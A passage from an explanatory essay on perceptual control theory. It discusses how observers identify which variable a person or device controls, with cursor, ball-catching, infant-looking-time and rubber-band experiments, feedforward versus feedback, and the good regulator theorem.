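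The equations show why this works. Suppose the three disturbances are unrelated and equally large, and the player holds the first character perfectly still. H must then equal −D₁, so the third character's position is D₃ − D₁, which has a correlation of 0.71 with D₃. The second character's position has the same correlation with D₂. A real player can't hold the first character perfectly still, but the correlation between its position and D₁ would be close to zero. That correlation also stays low if the player moves the character to reach doughnuts, as it did when Kennaway varied the reference in his simulation.

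Powers pointed out that the person could control other things on the same screen. With a handle that moves the first two cursors in opposite directions, the person can easily keep them level with each other while both wander. To do this perfectly, H must equal (D₂ − D₁)/2, which puts both cursors at (D₁ + D₂)/2. The table gives the stability factor of each candidate in the two cases, again with unrelated and equally large disturbances.

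| Candidate | Person holds the first cursor still | Person keeps the first cursor level with the second |
|---|---|---|
| First cursor | 1 | 0.5 |
| Second cursor | −1 | 0.5 |
| Third cursor | −1 | −0.5 |
| Gap between first and second | 0 | 1 |
| Gap between first and third | 0 | 0 |

In the second case, the person is controlling the gap between two of the cursors perfectly, but an observer who considered only the three cursors would mistake this for weak control of each of the two. The last row stays at zero because the handle moves the first and third cursors equally and so can't change the gap between them.

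Powers listed further possibilities, such as keeping all three cursors in a straight line or making one of them swing slowly back and forth. He thought the number of variables someone might control on this simple screen was unlimited, so the observer's list of candidates will never be complete.

### Variables that move together

Two candidates may also be so closely related that controlling one nearly controls the other. In *Control of Size*, the computer varies the height of a rectangle, and the person adjusts its width to keep its "size" equal to that of a circle. The person might be controlling the rectangle's area or its perimeter. Marken uses this example on his site to show that a verbal description of a controlled variable isn't precise enough, since "size" fits both.

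Suppose the person keeps the area at exactly 100 square centimetres while the height takes the values 5, 8, 10, 12.5 and 20 centimetres. The width has to be 20, 12.5, 10, 8 and 5 centimetres, so the perimeter is 50, 41, 40, 41 and 50 centimetres. If the width had stayed at 10, the perimeter would have ranged from 30 to 60, with a variance of about 103. Its actual variance is 21, which gives a stability factor of 0.80, so the perimeter looks fairly well controlled even though the person isn't controlling it.

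A smaller disturbance makes the problem worse. With heights of only 8, 10 and 12.5 centimetres, the perimeter's stability factor rises to 0.98. Few people would control the area much better than that, so the two scores might be too close to separate. The observer should therefore make the height vary widely. Plotting width against height also helps, because controlling the area produces a curve and controlling the perimeter produces a straight line.

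When two candidate variables rise and fall together under every disturbance so far, the observer needs a new disturbance that affects only one of them. *Just Following Instructions*, on Marken's MindReadings site, asks people to keep a coloured disk about a quarter of an inch wide while the computer disturbs its size. The six grey disks around it stay the same size in the first phase, and the person seems to be controlling the width of the coloured disk, as instructed. In the second phase, the grey disks grow and shrink. In the sample results, control of the coloured disk is then nearly three times less accurate, and the disk grows and shrinks along with the grey ones.

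Marken interprets this as the person controlling the relationship between the coloured disk and its surroundings all along. One could also say that they were trying to control the disk's size but misjudged it, as a thermostat misreads a room's temperature when a candle is beside its sensor. For Marken these are probably the same thing, since in his theory people control what they perceive. An instructor who saw only the coloured disk would wrongly conclude that the person had stopped trying.

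### Distance or angle

Sometimes disturbances can't show which of two variables a person is controlling, because the person would oppose every disturbance the same way in either case. In *Doing Research on Purpose*, Marken (2014) recommends using computer models when experimental manipulation alone can't identify the variable. The observer builds a separate model to control each candidate and checks which model behaves more like the person.

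Marken used this approach to study a simple tracking task. A target moved up and down a screen at random, and the participant used a mouse to keep a cursor level with it. The participant might have been controlling the vertical distance between the two, which is the obvious guess, or the angle of an imaginary line from cursor to target, since the cursor was off to one side. Both quantities are zero when the cursor is level with the target, and moving the mouse corrects both.

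The angle of the line depends on the horizontal separation, but the vertical distance does not. If the cursor is 10 pixels too low and 100 pixels to the side, the line slopes at 5.7 degrees. If it is 980 pixels to the side, the same vertical error produces a slope of only 0.6 degrees. As the separation grows, someone who responds to the angle will therefore respond more weakly to the same vertical error, meaning their gain is lower, and will track less accurately. Separation should not affect the accuracy of someone who responds to the vertical distance.

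After some practice, two people each did ten one-minute trials in random order, with an easy and a difficult target movement at each of five separations from 0 to 980 pixels. Both people tracked less accurately as the separation grew. The angle model's performance declined in the same way, and R², the squared correlation between the model's scores and the person's, averaged 0.99 over the two participants. The distance model performed about equally well at every separation, and its R² was 0.51.

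An R² of 0.99 is weaker evidence of a good fit than it sounds, because correlation doesn't depend on the overall level of the scores. The angle model tracked much better than people did at every separation, and Marken had to add random noise equal to 3% of the output's range to make its performance match theirs.

He also revised the distance model, supposing that people can't see small vertical distances when the cursor is far to the side. He added a band around zero within which the error counted as zero. With the band's width fitted at each separation, this model matched the people's scores as well as the noisy angle model did. But it needed four fitted widths, whereas the angle model needed only one noise level, and the distance model didn't explain why the band should widen.

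To decide between them, Marken compared each model's cursor movements with the person's. The noisy angle model matched both participants' movements more closely, especially at wide separations. As the separation grew, the participants' cursors and the angle model's wandered more around the target, while the distance model's cursor tended to stay a constant distance from it. He concluded that distance can be rejected as the controlled variable.

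This conclusion goes somewhat beyond the evidence. The comparison used five separations and two people, one of whom was probably Marken himself, judging by the initials R.M. His t statistics for the difference between the models, 3.37 and 2.76, correspond to two-sided p-values of about 0.03 and 0.05. The distance model may also have been the wrong alternative to test. People presumably see the vertical gap less precisely when they can't look straight at both objects, which could make their perception noisier without creating a band they can't see at all. A distance model with noise that grew with the separation would also wander around the target more at wide separations.

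A stricter test would use the trials at one separation to set each model's gain, then predict the results at the others. Powers recommended this general approach. In a 1995 comment on the paper *Models and their worlds*, he wrote that physical scientists look for a change in conditions under which a theory has to predict an effect nobody has observed.

### Catching balls and chasing helicopters

Research on how people catch a ball faces the same difficulty in a more natural setting. One theory is that fielders work out where the ball will land and run there. Another is that they run so that the ball appears to travel along a straight line. A third is that they control how fast the ball seems to rise. All three predict that the fielder will start and finish in the same places, and their predicted paths between those places differ only slightly.

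The third theory is based on a calculation Chapman published in 1968. Let α be the angle at which the fielder looks up at the ball. If there is no air resistance and the fielder is standing where the ball will land, tan α increases at a constant rate. Suppose the ball is in the air for 4 seconds, its horizontal speed is 20 metres per second, and gravity is 10 metres per second squared. After 1 second the ball is 15 metres up and 60 metres away, so tan α is 0.25. After 2 seconds it is 0.5, and after 3 seconds it is 0.75.

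For a fielder standing 10 metres too far back, the three values are 0.21, 0.40 and 0.50, so the rise slows. If he is 10 metres too far forward, they are 0.30, 0.67 and 1.50, and the rise speeds up. A fielder could therefore run forward when the rise slows and backward when it speeds up, and reach the ball without predicting where it will land. He would be controlling the acceleration of tan α, with a reference of zero.

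Real balls meet air resistance, so this calculation can't show what real fielders do. McLeod, Reed and Dienes proposed that a fielder keeps his angle of gaze rising at a decreasing rate, and separately controls how fast he has to turn sideways to keep looking at the ball. They simulated a fielder following these two rules, and the simulated path was indistinguishable from those of real fielders running to catch balls thrown in the same way.

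*The Baseball Catching Simulation* compares the paths of real fielders with those produced by Marken's control model. The paths are similar, although his simulated fielder sometimes backs up more than the real ones did. He suggests this may be due to the particular balls in the real study or to real fielders' use of head movements. According to Marken's *The Frisbee Catching Simulation*, the same model also reproduces how a Frisbee appears to move from the viewpoint of a dog chasing it. If separately developed models can each match real catches this closely, a good match is weak evidence for any one of them.

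During an ordinary catch, some of the variables a fielder might be controlling change together, so an experimenter disturbs the ball to tell them apart. In virtual reality, the experimenter can switch a ball from a curved path to a straight one in mid-flight, which no real ball would do, and see which relationships the fielder keeps constant. Shaffer, Marken and colleagues (2013), in *Chasin' choppers*, had people pursue toy helicopters for a similar reason. A helicopter changes course unpredictably, and each change affects the proposed variables differently.

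Ohio State University's *Blind(fold)ed by Science* describes other research Shaffer took part in, on people trying to intercept a running ball carrier. The participants kept a constant angle between their own heading and the direction of the runner, even when blindfolded, presumably by listening. Someone who holds that angle constant will end up ahead of a steadily moving runner without predicting anything, although the university describes the participants as running to where they expected the runner to be.

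The blindfolds reveal a problem with Powers's eighth step. If control continues after the observer blocks a sensor, Powers concludes that it was the wrong sensor. Applied to these participants, this rule would imply that sighted people don't use their eyes to chase a runner. More likely, they can use either sight or hearing, in which case the observer would have to block both to stop them.

Researchers have also used the Test, or similar methods, to study how crickets control their posture, how rats hoard food and how first-year college students maintain their self-image. Self-image is harder to test than a cursor because calculating a stability factor requires knowing how much the self-image would have changed if the person had done nothing to defend it.

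### The right size and speed of disturbance

As Kennaway's simulation with fast disturbances showed, an observer can miss a controller by pushing too quickly. If the disturbance to his integrating controller rises and falls in a smooth wave that repeats every T seconds, solving the equations gives:

S = k² / (k² + ω²), where ω = 2π / T

With a gain of 1 per second, the stability factor is 0.99 for a wave that repeats every minute, 0.48 for one that repeats every 6 seconds, and 0.02 for one that repeats every second. In his rubber-band game, Runkel tells the experimenter to move smoothly and not too fast, because the aim is to watch the other player succeed.

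A disturbance can also be too small, as with the rectangle, where a narrow range of heights made area and perimeter look alike. The best disturbances are as large as the controller can handle. The observer doesn't know this limit in advance and may have to find it by gradually increasing the disturbance until control begins to fail.

### Objections to the method

Powers thought the three-cursor experiment could prove that "all of the life sciences have been using the wrong model". He reasoned that a stimulus with almost no correlation with a response can't be its cause. By his own account, a handful of psychologists supported his theory, another handful attacked it, and most ignored it.

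A behaviourist could reply that the low correlation rules out only the simple stimulus-response theory that the cursor's position at each moment determines the handle's position at that moment. The cursor's position might instead determine how fast the handle moves, as in Kennaway's integrating controller, and the movement would still be a response to something the person sees. Powers could answer that a response which alters its own stimulus is what he means by a control system. If so, the experiment supports his model but refutes a narrower theory than he claimed it did.

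Some of his followers make a similar mistake. An article in The Psychologist, the British Psychological Society's magazine, states that a key prediction of the theory is that input and output will have no reliable statistical relationship when someone controls a perception at a fixed value. The thermostat in the first section, with its correlation of −1, is a counterexample. Someone who required there to be no correlation would reject a working controller.

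Another objection is that no series of failed Tests could show that a piece of behaviour isn't control. If the person doesn't counteract a disturbance to one variable, a supporter of the theory can say that the person was controlling another, and Powers's list of variables is unlimited. The theory also gives the observer little help in choosing the next guess. Powers wanted researchers to start by collecting as many examples as possible of variables that people can control. He thought it might be best to do this unsystematically, so that no theory of what people ought to control would restrict the search.

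This objection is serious for the claim that all behaviour is control, but much less serious for a comparison between specific variables. If an observer is testing whether someone is controlling area or perimeter, each guess gives a definite prediction, and at least one must be wrong. And if 20 plausible variables all move as freely as they would without a controller, it is more reasonable to doubt that there is one, even though a twenty-first might be controlled.

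Different people may also control different variables while doing the same task. When 22 people learned a simulated marksmanship game over six days, about half chased the target with their eyes before shooting, while the other half looked ahead of it and waited for it to arrive. An observer testing whether players kept their gaze close to the target would have gotten different results depending on the player. Marken's two trackers both behaved more like the angle model, but a third person might not have.

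## How well people recognise control when they see it

Outside a laboratory, people usually judge what someone is trying to achieve by watching what they do, and seldom by disturbing a variable and measuring how strongly it resists. The psychologist Fritz Heider argued in 1958 that people use much the same cue as Kennaway's observer. He separated personal causation, in which someone brings about a result on purpose, from impersonal causation. He thought the mark of personal causation was equifinality, which means reaching the same end from different starting points or by different means. For example, a person who wants to hit a hiker with a rock can walk round a wall that the hiker is sheltering behind, whereas a falling rock doesn't change course.

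If Heider was right, people who have worked out someone's goal should expect that person's actions to change when the circumstances do. Much of the evidence comes from infants. Researchers show them one event repeatedly until they lose interest, then show altered versions and time how long they look at each. A longer look suggests that the infant didn't expect the event.

### What infants expect to stay the same

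*The role of behavioral cues in understanding goal-directed actions in infancy* (Biro, Csibra and Gergely, 2007) describes an influential experiment of this kind by Amanda Woodward. Infants of six and nine months watched a hand reach repeatedly for one of two toys. Woodward then swapped the toys' positions. The infants looked longer when the hand went to the old place and grasped the other toy than when it went to the new place and grasped the same toy. They apparently expected the hand to reach for the same toy, even though that took a different movement. When a rod or a mechanical claw did the reaching, infants of the same ages showed no such expectation.

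Woo (2023), in *Infants rationally infer the goals of other people's reaches*, reports similar results with three-month-olds, who can't yet reach for things themselves. Some saw a person reach for the same object wherever it was, and inferred that the object was the goal. Others saw a person reach to the same place whatever was there, and inferred that the place was the goal. The passenger in the second section narrowed down the driver's destination in the same way, by taking several rides and keeping only what they had in common. Three-month-olds who watched a person make passive movements showed no sign of inferring a goal.

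*Goal representation in the infant brain* describes one view, that infants recognise the goals of other people's actions by matching them to actions they can perform. The same paper notes that infants also attribute goals to non-human things whose movements they could never copy. Woo's finding that infants recognised the goal of a reach before they had learned to reach is also difficult for this view to explain.

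In experiments with infants aged six to twelve months, Biro and Leslie tested the effect of varying an action. They showed the infants a hand poking a toy, which is a less familiar action than grasping. The infants attributed a goal to the hand when it reached the same outcome in varied ways. When a wooden rod replaced the hand, the older infants attributed a goal to it if it moved by itself and had a conspicuous effect. The youngest did so only if the rod's approach also varied.

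Kamewari and colleagues suggested in 2005 that infants of six and a half months attribute goals only to humans and humanlike robots. But Csibra found in 2008 that infants of that age also attributed a goal to a plain moving box, provided the box slightly varied its approach (*Goal attribution to inanimate agents by 6.5-month-old infants*). Variation therefore seems to matter most when nothing else about the object suggests a goal.

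*Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age* (Gergely, Nádasdy and colleagues, 1995) reports the best-known infant experiment. The action didn't vary in the first phase, when infants watched an animation of a small circle repeatedly jumping over a barrier to reach a large circle. The researchers then removed the barrier and showed the infants either the same jump or a straight path to the large circle. The infants looked longer at the jump, although they had already seen it many times and the straight path was new.

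*Teleological and referential understanding of action in infancy* (Csibra, 2003) reports that nine-month-olds responded in the same way. In a control condition, the barrier stood behind the small circle, so the jump cleared nothing. Infants who had watched this version did not look longer at the jump afterwards, so the reaction in the main experiment can't have been simple surprise at seeing something jump over an empty space.

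These infants had seen only one path, so they weren't relying on observed variation. They knew what the barrier did, and they expected the path to change once it was gone. Csibra proposes that infants attribute a goal when an action is an efficient way to reach some end in the circumstances. Statistical models of goal attribution use the same assumption.

Infants can apparently do this even when nothing reaches its goal. Csibra describes an animation in which a small ball slips through a narrow gap between two barriers. The big ball following it goes round them, then continues in the direction in which the small one left the screen. Twelve-month-olds never saw it catch up, but when the researchers widened the gap, infants looked longer if the big ball still took the detour. When the researchers extended the scene to show the small ball stopping, infants looked longer if the big ball went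 past it than if it stopped beside it. Wagner and Carey (2005) tested the chase again in *12-Month-Old Infants Represent Probable Endings of Motion Events*, with extra controls for the total amount of motion and for a beginning without a chase. Csibra describes an earlier report of their work as a replication.

In some experiments, infants stopped expecting someone to pursue an earlier goal once new objects appeared, so researchers suggested that infants need to know what the person prefers before they expect the pursuit to continue. But *Nine-months-old infants do not need to know what the agent prefers* reports that infants still expected it to continue when new objects appeared, as long as the original action had been efficient.

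Infants also seem not to consider at first where an object's energy comes from, which is one criterion that separates controllers from passive systems. *Goal attribution without agency cues*, a 1999 follow-up to the jumping circle, concludes that infants can attribute a goal to something without first identifying it as a person, an animal or an agent. Biro and colleagues agree that infants initially attribute goals whether or not an object seems to move under its own power, but add that infants soon come to expect objects with goals to move under their own power.

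None of the moving circles and balls in these animations had a goal, because the researchers had fixed every path in advance. The infants wrongly concluded that the shapes had goals, as the researchers intended. The experiments therefore show that infants look for goals and what evidence they use, but not how often they are right.

### Purpose in moving shapes

Adults make the same mistake. In 1944, Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people a short film of two triangles and a circle moving around a rectangle, part of which opened and closed. *The Development of Anthropomorphism in Interaction* reports that most viewers, asked to describe the film, told a connected story about human beings. Later researchers found much the same with other adults and with children. People may begin to notice such shapes soon after birth. *When shapes are more than shapes*, a review of this research, says that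 babies a couple of days old prefer to look at shapes that start moving by themselves or change speed.

Most of these viewers presumably didn't believe that a triangle wanted anything. But anyone who inferred a controller on the screen would have been wrong, because nothing there senses anything. If a viewer put a hand in front of a triangle, the triangle would keep moving along the same path. As with the pinball machine, the purpose behind the movements belonged to the people who made the film.

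Viewers also can't discover their mistake from the film. A real pursuer meets obstacles that nobody arranged for it, and sometimes it fails. In an animation, one person draws both the obstacle and the detour around it, so the result can look more purposeful than most real behaviour.

### The knot and the dot

People can also watch someone pursue a real goal without seeing what it is. Willett, Marken and colleagues (2017), in *Control blindness*, measured how often this happens, using a version of the rubber-band game from the previous section. A figure-eight rubber band with a knot in the middle lies against a whiteboard marked with a dot. Two people each put a pen through one loop and pull, and their pens trace lines on the board. The person on the right, the demonstrator, moves his pen about. The person on the left has been secretly told to keep the knot over the dot.

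The knot's position depends equally on both pens. If P is its distance from the dot, O the position of the left pen and D the position of the right pen, then P = O + D, as in the heated room. Keeping P at zero requires O to equal −D, so the left pen draws an upside-down copy of whatever the demonstrator draws. In the researchers' video, the copy looked a bit like two kangaroos boxing.

The video lasts 32 seconds. The researchers told viewers that the person on the left was following an instruction and asked them to write down what it was.

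| Viewers | Number | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Study 1: visitors to university open days | 102 | 0 |
| Study 2: online, told that the band has a knot | 203 | 26 (13%) |
| Study 3: asked to watch the knot | 40 | 5 (13%) |
| Study 3: asked to watch the left pen | 39 | 4 (10%) |

The figures for the second and third studies exclude people who had seen the demonstration before. In the online study, those people had about 20 times the odds of answering correctly.

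Many viewers thought the person was drawing something, such as the kangaroos, a horse or a map of Crete. Others thought he was copying the demonstrator, doing the opposite of him or trying to stop him from drawing something. One suggested that he was keeping the rubber band under strain, which correctly treats him as controlling a variable but names the wrong one.

"Doing the opposite" accurately describes how the left pen moved. The viewers who gave this answer had noticed the strong negative correlation between the action and the disturbance, but mistook it for the goal. The same kind of correlation, between oil and weather, misled Friedman's analysts.

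After collecting the answers, the researchers in the first two studies suggested the correct explanation and replayed the video. Most viewers now found the explanation convincing. But in the online study, about a third of the new viewers rated its likelihood of being right at 3 out of 5 or lower, even after watching the knot stay near the dot with that explanation in mind.

### Was it inattention?

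In their third study, Willett and colleagues tested whether viewers failed because they were watching the pens and not the knot. They concluded this was unlikely, since about as many people failed when asked to watch the knot as when asked to watch the pen.

This is fairly weak evidence. The viewers rated how much of the time they had watched each thing, from 0 (none) to 10 (all). Those who were supposed to watch the knot rated it 4.8 on average and the pen 4.3, so they had divided their attention about equally. The groups were also small. With 5 correct answers out of 40 against 4 out of 39, a standard 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 12 percentage points in favour of watching the pen to 16 in favour of watching the knot. Watching the knot more steadily might help a good deal. The study does show that people can look at the knot for a good part of the video and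 still miss what is happening to it.

Four of the 39 pen-watchers gave the right answer, which is also odd because none of the 102 viewers in the first study did. The procedure was nearly the same, and if both groups were equally good at the task, all four correct answers would fall in the smaller group only about once in 200 times. Scoring may partly explain the difference. In the first study, answers that combined the right goal with a wrong one had a separate category, whereas in the third the researchers scored every answer as either correct or incorrect.

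The wording of the question is a less likely explanation for the wrong answers. Willett and colleagues point to two earlier experiments with tracking tasks, one by Jordan and Hershberger and one by Marken, in which viewers chose from a list of possible intentions and most also chose wrongly.

But the question limits what we can conclude from the results about the black-box inference. Every viewer knew from the start that the person on the left had an instruction, so nobody had to work out whether he had a goal. Kennaway's observer wants to know whether a controller exists, and might be satisfied without knowing what it controls. Someone who wrongly thought the person was trying to draw kangaroos was still right that he had a goal.

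### A model with only one goal

To show that the drawing was a side effect, Willett and colleagues built a computer model that controls only the knot's position, with one controller for the horizontal direction and one for the vertical. Both adjust their output gradually, like the heating in the first section. The researchers measured the demonstrator's pen positions from the video frames, gave them to the model as the disturbance, and compared the model's pen movements with the real ones.

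The correlation between the two was 0.98. The model's typical error was 5.1 pixels, while the real pen moved over a range of about 155 pixels. The model also drew the boxing kangaroos, although it had no picture to aim at and, unlike the viewers, could not see the demonstrator's pen.

The model fitted best when its reference was a point about 34 pixels from the dot, mostly to the left. With the reference exactly on the dot, the typical error rose from 3% to 7% of the range. The researchers explain the offset by parallax. The person viewed the board from an angle, and the knot was slightly in front of it, so the knot appeared to him to cover the dot when it was actually to one side. Like the thermostat with the candle beside it, he controlled the quantity as he sensed it. A viewer who measured the knot's true distance from the dot would have found a steady error and might have thought him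 careless.

This model shows that controlling the knot is enough to produce the drawing, but not that the person had no other goal. A model that mirrored the demonstrator's pen around a suitable point would presumably have matched the movements about as well, because good control of the knot makes O nearly equal to −D. The researchers also fitted the model's six settings to the same 32 seconds of video they used to judge it. The main reason to think the person was controlling the knot is that the researchers knew what he had been told to do.

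An experimenter without that knowledge would have to find a disturbance for which the two goals require different movements. Suppose the demonstrator's half of the band were twice as stiff as the other half. A person holding the knot still would have to move the left pen roughly twice as far as the demonstrator moved his, while a person mirroring him would move it the same distance.

One could also object that the person had several goals at once. Powers's theory arranges goals in a hierarchy, and Willett and colleagues accept that this person pulled on the band to keep the knot over the dot, and kept it there to follow instructions. They reply that they asked viewers only about the instruction. That answer is fair for the drawing, which wasn't a goal at any level.

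### Writing a word by accident

Mansell, Curtis and Zink (2019), in *Observers fail to detect that behavior is the control of perception*, tried a similar experiment with live performers, testing 164 people in pairs. In each pair, an actor used a mouse to keep a dot at the centre of a circle while the computer pushed the dot away. An observer watched both the actor and the screen, which also showed the path of the mouse. The computer's pushes traced an inverted, handwritten "hello", so an actor who cancelled them would write "hello" the right way up.

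Most observers thought the actor's instruction was to write "hello". The actors described their task as holding the dot inside the circle, and most didn't know that their mouse had spelled out a word. Mansell told his university's press office that the two sets of answers contradicted each other almost 100 percent, according to Addelman (2019), in *Theories underpinning psychological practice 'wrong'*. This seems loose, since the same press release says that most actors, not all, were unaware of the word.

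The observers' mistake was reasonable. Ordinary disturbances almost never make a person write a legible word by accident, so someone who sees "hello" appear on a screen has excellent reason to think that somebody meant to write it. In this case it was the researchers, who had put the word into the disturbance. As with Heider and Simmel's film, the observers correctly detected a purpose but attributed it to the wrong party.

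Evidence for the right answer was also on the screen throughout, but most observers didn't use it. The mouse was moving, yet the dot stayed near the centre of its circle. Anyone who knows that a mouse normally moves a dot could infer that something else was cancelling the mouse's effect, just as someone who sees the heating vary in a room that stays at the same temperature can infer that the weather is changing.

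Mansell concludes from the study that psychologists too often trust an onlooker's view of behaviour, and that the theories behind most therapies and stop-smoking programmes need re-evaluating. The experiment supports the warning about onlookers, at least when somebody has set up the situation to mislead them. It doesn't show whether a smoking programme works, which depends on how many people stop smoking.

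### When the goal is easy to see

The infants and the adults faced different tasks, so the results don't show that people get worse at this as they grow up. Adults also do well in some experiments. Barrett and colleagues, for example, reported in 2005 that people can judge intentions accurately from motion alone. Willett and colleagues object that such studies use programmed animations or people acting out an intention, so there is no independent check on what the goal was. They also suggest that the motion in those studies made the supposed goal more obvious.

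In the infant animations, the goal is a large circle in plain view, and the small circle travels to it and stops. Success with the knot means keeping it still, which people may not think of as something a person could be doing. Willett and colleagues tested part of this explanation by mentioning the knot in their second study and asking people to watch it in their third. The second study had more correct answers than the first, but its participants were a different group and ten years older on average, so mentioning the knot may not be the reason. The researchers didn't draw attention to the dot in the second or third study before people answered. A viewer who watches the knot without noticing the dot has little reason to see the knot's position as a target.

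The left pen's trace may also have distracted viewers from the knot, as Willett and colleagues suspect, but neither they nor Mansell and colleagues varied the trace. The demonstrator could have moved his pen back and forth along a line, so that the left pen drew a line instead of a pair of kangaroos, or both people could have used pens without ink. If many more viewers then named the knot, that would be good evidence that the picture had misled the earlier viewers.

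Research on other tasks makes this explanation plausible. Schachner and Carey found in 2013 that when people can't explain an intentional movement by anything it achieves, they see the movement itself as the goal. Infants seem to do something similar. In a 2002 experiment by Gergely and colleagues, which Csibra describes, 14-month-olds watched a woman switch on a light by touching it with her forehead. Most infants later copied the movement if her hands had been free, but only a minority did if she had been using both hands to hold a blanket around her. With her hands occupied, the forehead was just a way to switch on the light, and an infant with free hands could use those instead. A viewer who doesn't see what the left pen's strange path is for may likewise conclude that the path itself is the goal.

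People's knowledge of the objects probably matters too. Pens on a whiteboard are normally for drawing, and an experimenter who gives someone a pen often wants a picture. Similarly, when we see someone turning a steering wheel, we assume that they are trying to keep the car in its lane, and we are usually right because we know what a steering wheel is for. Few people would say that the driver was trying to trace a pattern with his hands. *Study reveals how little we know about each other's intentions*, a University of Manchester press release about the rubber-band study, nevertheless uses driving as an example of how easily we could be wrong. No experiment here compared familiar controlled variables with unfamiliar ones, so the size of this effect is unknown.

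The remaining difference is whether viewers can see what would have happened without the action. Infants have passed tests of this, expecting the circle to change its path when they had seen the barrier in its way, but not when the barrier had been behind it. Woodward and Sommerville found something similar in 12-month-olds who watched a hand open a transparent box and take a toy. When the toy was inside the box, the infants treated opening it as a step towards the toy, and expected the hand to open the other box after the toys swapped places. When the toy had been in front of the box, so the hand didn't need to open it, they had no such expectation.

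A viewer of the rubber-band video has to imagine that the demonstrator's pen would drag the knot across the board if the left pen stayed still, because the left pen keeps moving and the knot never gets far. The "hello" experiment is harder still, because the observer can't see the disturbance. Neither group of researchers tested whether adults fail because they have to imagine what would happen without control. One way to test this would be to first show some viewers a short clip in which the person on the left holds his pen still and the knot follows the demonstrator's pen. If they did much better than viewers who first saw an unrelated clip, the main difficulty would be picturing what the knot would have done.

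## What the inference says about the mechanism inside

An observer who realises that someone is keeping the knot over the dot still doesn't know how the person does it. Likewise, a box that holds a room at 20°C might sense the room's temperature, the weather outside or both, and it might or might not contain something like a map of the house.

### Sensing the result or the cause

Feedback responds to the result, and feedforward responds to a disturbance before it affects the result. A boiler controlled by a thermometer on an outside wall uses feedforward. Its record can look much like a thermostat's until the house is warmed by something the thermometer doesn't measure, such as the body heat of thirty guests.

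For a stricter test than a party provides, an observer can toss a coin every hour to decide whether to run a hidden electric heater in the living room. If the boiler consistently runs less while the heater is on, information about the coin toss must be reaching it. The most likely route is the room's warmth, though a boiler connected to the electricity meter could respond the same way. Repeating the test with an open window or a crowd of people can rule out the meter. If the boiler offsets all of these, it senses either the room's temperature or something that depends closely on it.

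A fault in the heating distinguishes the two explanations, as tired muscles do in Powers's argument. On the cold night in the first section, the unheated room would settle at 10°C. A feedforward boiler that supplies exactly 10 degrees of heat keeps it at 20°C. If limescale cuts the boiler's effect by a fifth, it supplies only 8 degrees and the room drops to 18°C, because the boiler doesn't sense the shortfall. With the thermostat, the same limescale reduces the gain from 19 to 15.2, and the room settles at 19.4°C instead of 19.5°C.

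A feedback controller can hold a result steady without sensing the disturbances acting on it. Kennaway says people commonly and naively assume that control systems work by sensing disturbances and calculating how to offset them. In the simulation where he left a tenth of the disturbance's variance unrecorded, a device that perfectly cancelled the recorded part would have left the result with a standard deviation of 0.318. The feedback controller, which sensed none of the disturbance, reduced the standard deviation to 0.046.

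He adds that feedforward fails completely when errors build up over time. Suppose a driver steered with closed eyes by calculating the wind's effect, and misjudged the car's sideways drift by 1 centimetre per second. The car would be 60 centimetres off course after a minute and 36 metres off after an hour.

Kennaway concludes that control is impossible without sensing the controlled variable and can't be more accurate than this measurement. In *Slaying Dragons #35*, Watkinson gives the example of a loudspeaker with a motion sensor on its diaphragm, the part that vibrates. Feedback makes the sensor move as intended, but if the diaphragm bends, the sound may not improve.

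Kennaway's first conclusion is partly a matter of definition. The boiler with the outdoor thermometer cut the room's variation to a tenth without sensing the room, but he wouldn't call that control. His second conclusion holds for a lasting error, such as one caused by a candle beside the thermostat, but is too strong for random errors. If each thermometer reading has an independent random error of 1 degree, the average of 100 readings has an error of about 0.1 degrees. A controller that acts on the average can therefore be more accurate than a single reading, as long as the room's temperature changes slowly.

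### What feedforward and prediction add

Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, took nearly the opposite view of feedback, calling it "primitive and demonstrably inferior". A feedback system can't act until there is an error, whereas a system that senses the cause can in principle prevent the error. In their example, a cow's brain makes its muscles and liver produce more heat when its blood cools. But if ice-cold air blows past the cow, its brain temperature rises without falling first, because its skin has already sensed the cold.

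These two positions are compatible, because feedback is slow to start and feedforward misses whatever it doesn't sense. Kennaway accepts that sensing some disturbances can improve a controller. If feedforward removes 90% of the cold night's effect on the room, the thermostat with a gain of 19 has only 1 degree left to correct, and the room settles at 19.95°C.

An observer can test for feedforward by checking whether heat production rises before the temperature falls, and for feedback by checking whether the cow responds to a hidden heater. The cow would presumably do both.

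Prediction helps most when actions take time to work. In the shower from an earlier section, water takes 5 seconds to travel from the tap, so someone who responds only to the water they feel has to adjust the tap slowly. Someone who knows how far to turn the tap for an extra 10 degrees can turn it that far at once and then wait. They have to remember having turned it, or they will turn it again while the water still feels cold. Engineers build the same idea into a controller called a Smith predictor, which allows for the expected effects of actions it has already taken. If a box's actions take a long time to work, but it still corrects errors faster than plain feedback could without overshooting, it probably makes some prediction of this kind.

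### Whether a thermostat contains a model

In the post with the candle exercise, Kennaway argued that a controller can work without any model of what it controls, any knowledge of the disturbances or any predictions. He didn't deny that some controllers have these things. He used "model" to mean signals inside the controller that relate to each other in the same way as the corresponding things outside. A thermostat has no such signals. Its designer had to know that heating warms a room, but the thermostat only applies a rule.

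His simulated walking robot shows how easily an observer can get this wrong. It walks around the side of a hill to reach food, and people who watch it tend to think it planned the route. The six-legged version contains 44 controllers of the simplest kind, each with an output proportional to its error. It has no information about the ground ahead or the number of pieces of food. It models only its own body, using the lengths of its limbs to calculate where its feet are.

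Several readers replied that a thermostat has an implicit model. Some pointed to the sensor, whose state corresponds to the room's temperature. Kennaway allowed that one could call this a trivial model, but said that a thermometer has it too and doesn't control anything. Others pointed to the wiring, which turns the heat up and not down when the room is cold, and so has built into it the assumption that heating warms the room. Kennaway answered that "implicit" here just meant that there was no model.

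Another reader proposed that a controller has a model whenever its state carries information about its surroundings. By this definition, every controller that offsets disturbances has a model, because its actions must be correlated with them, as the second section showed. Saying that a controller has a model in this sense therefore adds nothing to what the observer already knew.

The disagreement is partly about words, but it affects what an observer should expect to find in the box. One reader said he used to expect a computer inside any mechanism with complex, apparently purposeful behaviour, but no longer did. The idea of an implicit model is still useful for finding faults. For example, when a thermostat keeps making a room hotter, it helps the engineer to ask what the design assumed about the wiring.

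### The good regulator theorem

Conant and Ashby claimed to have proved that a regulator has to be a model of the system it regulates. In their setup, S is the state of the system, R is the regulator's action, and the two together determine an outcome, Z. (R is an action here, not a reference.) Each state has a fixed probability, and the regulator is described by how likely it is to choose each action in each state. The best regulator is the one that minimises the entropy of the outcome:

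H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z)

The entropy is zero if the outcome is always the same, and 1 bit if there are two equally likely outcomes.

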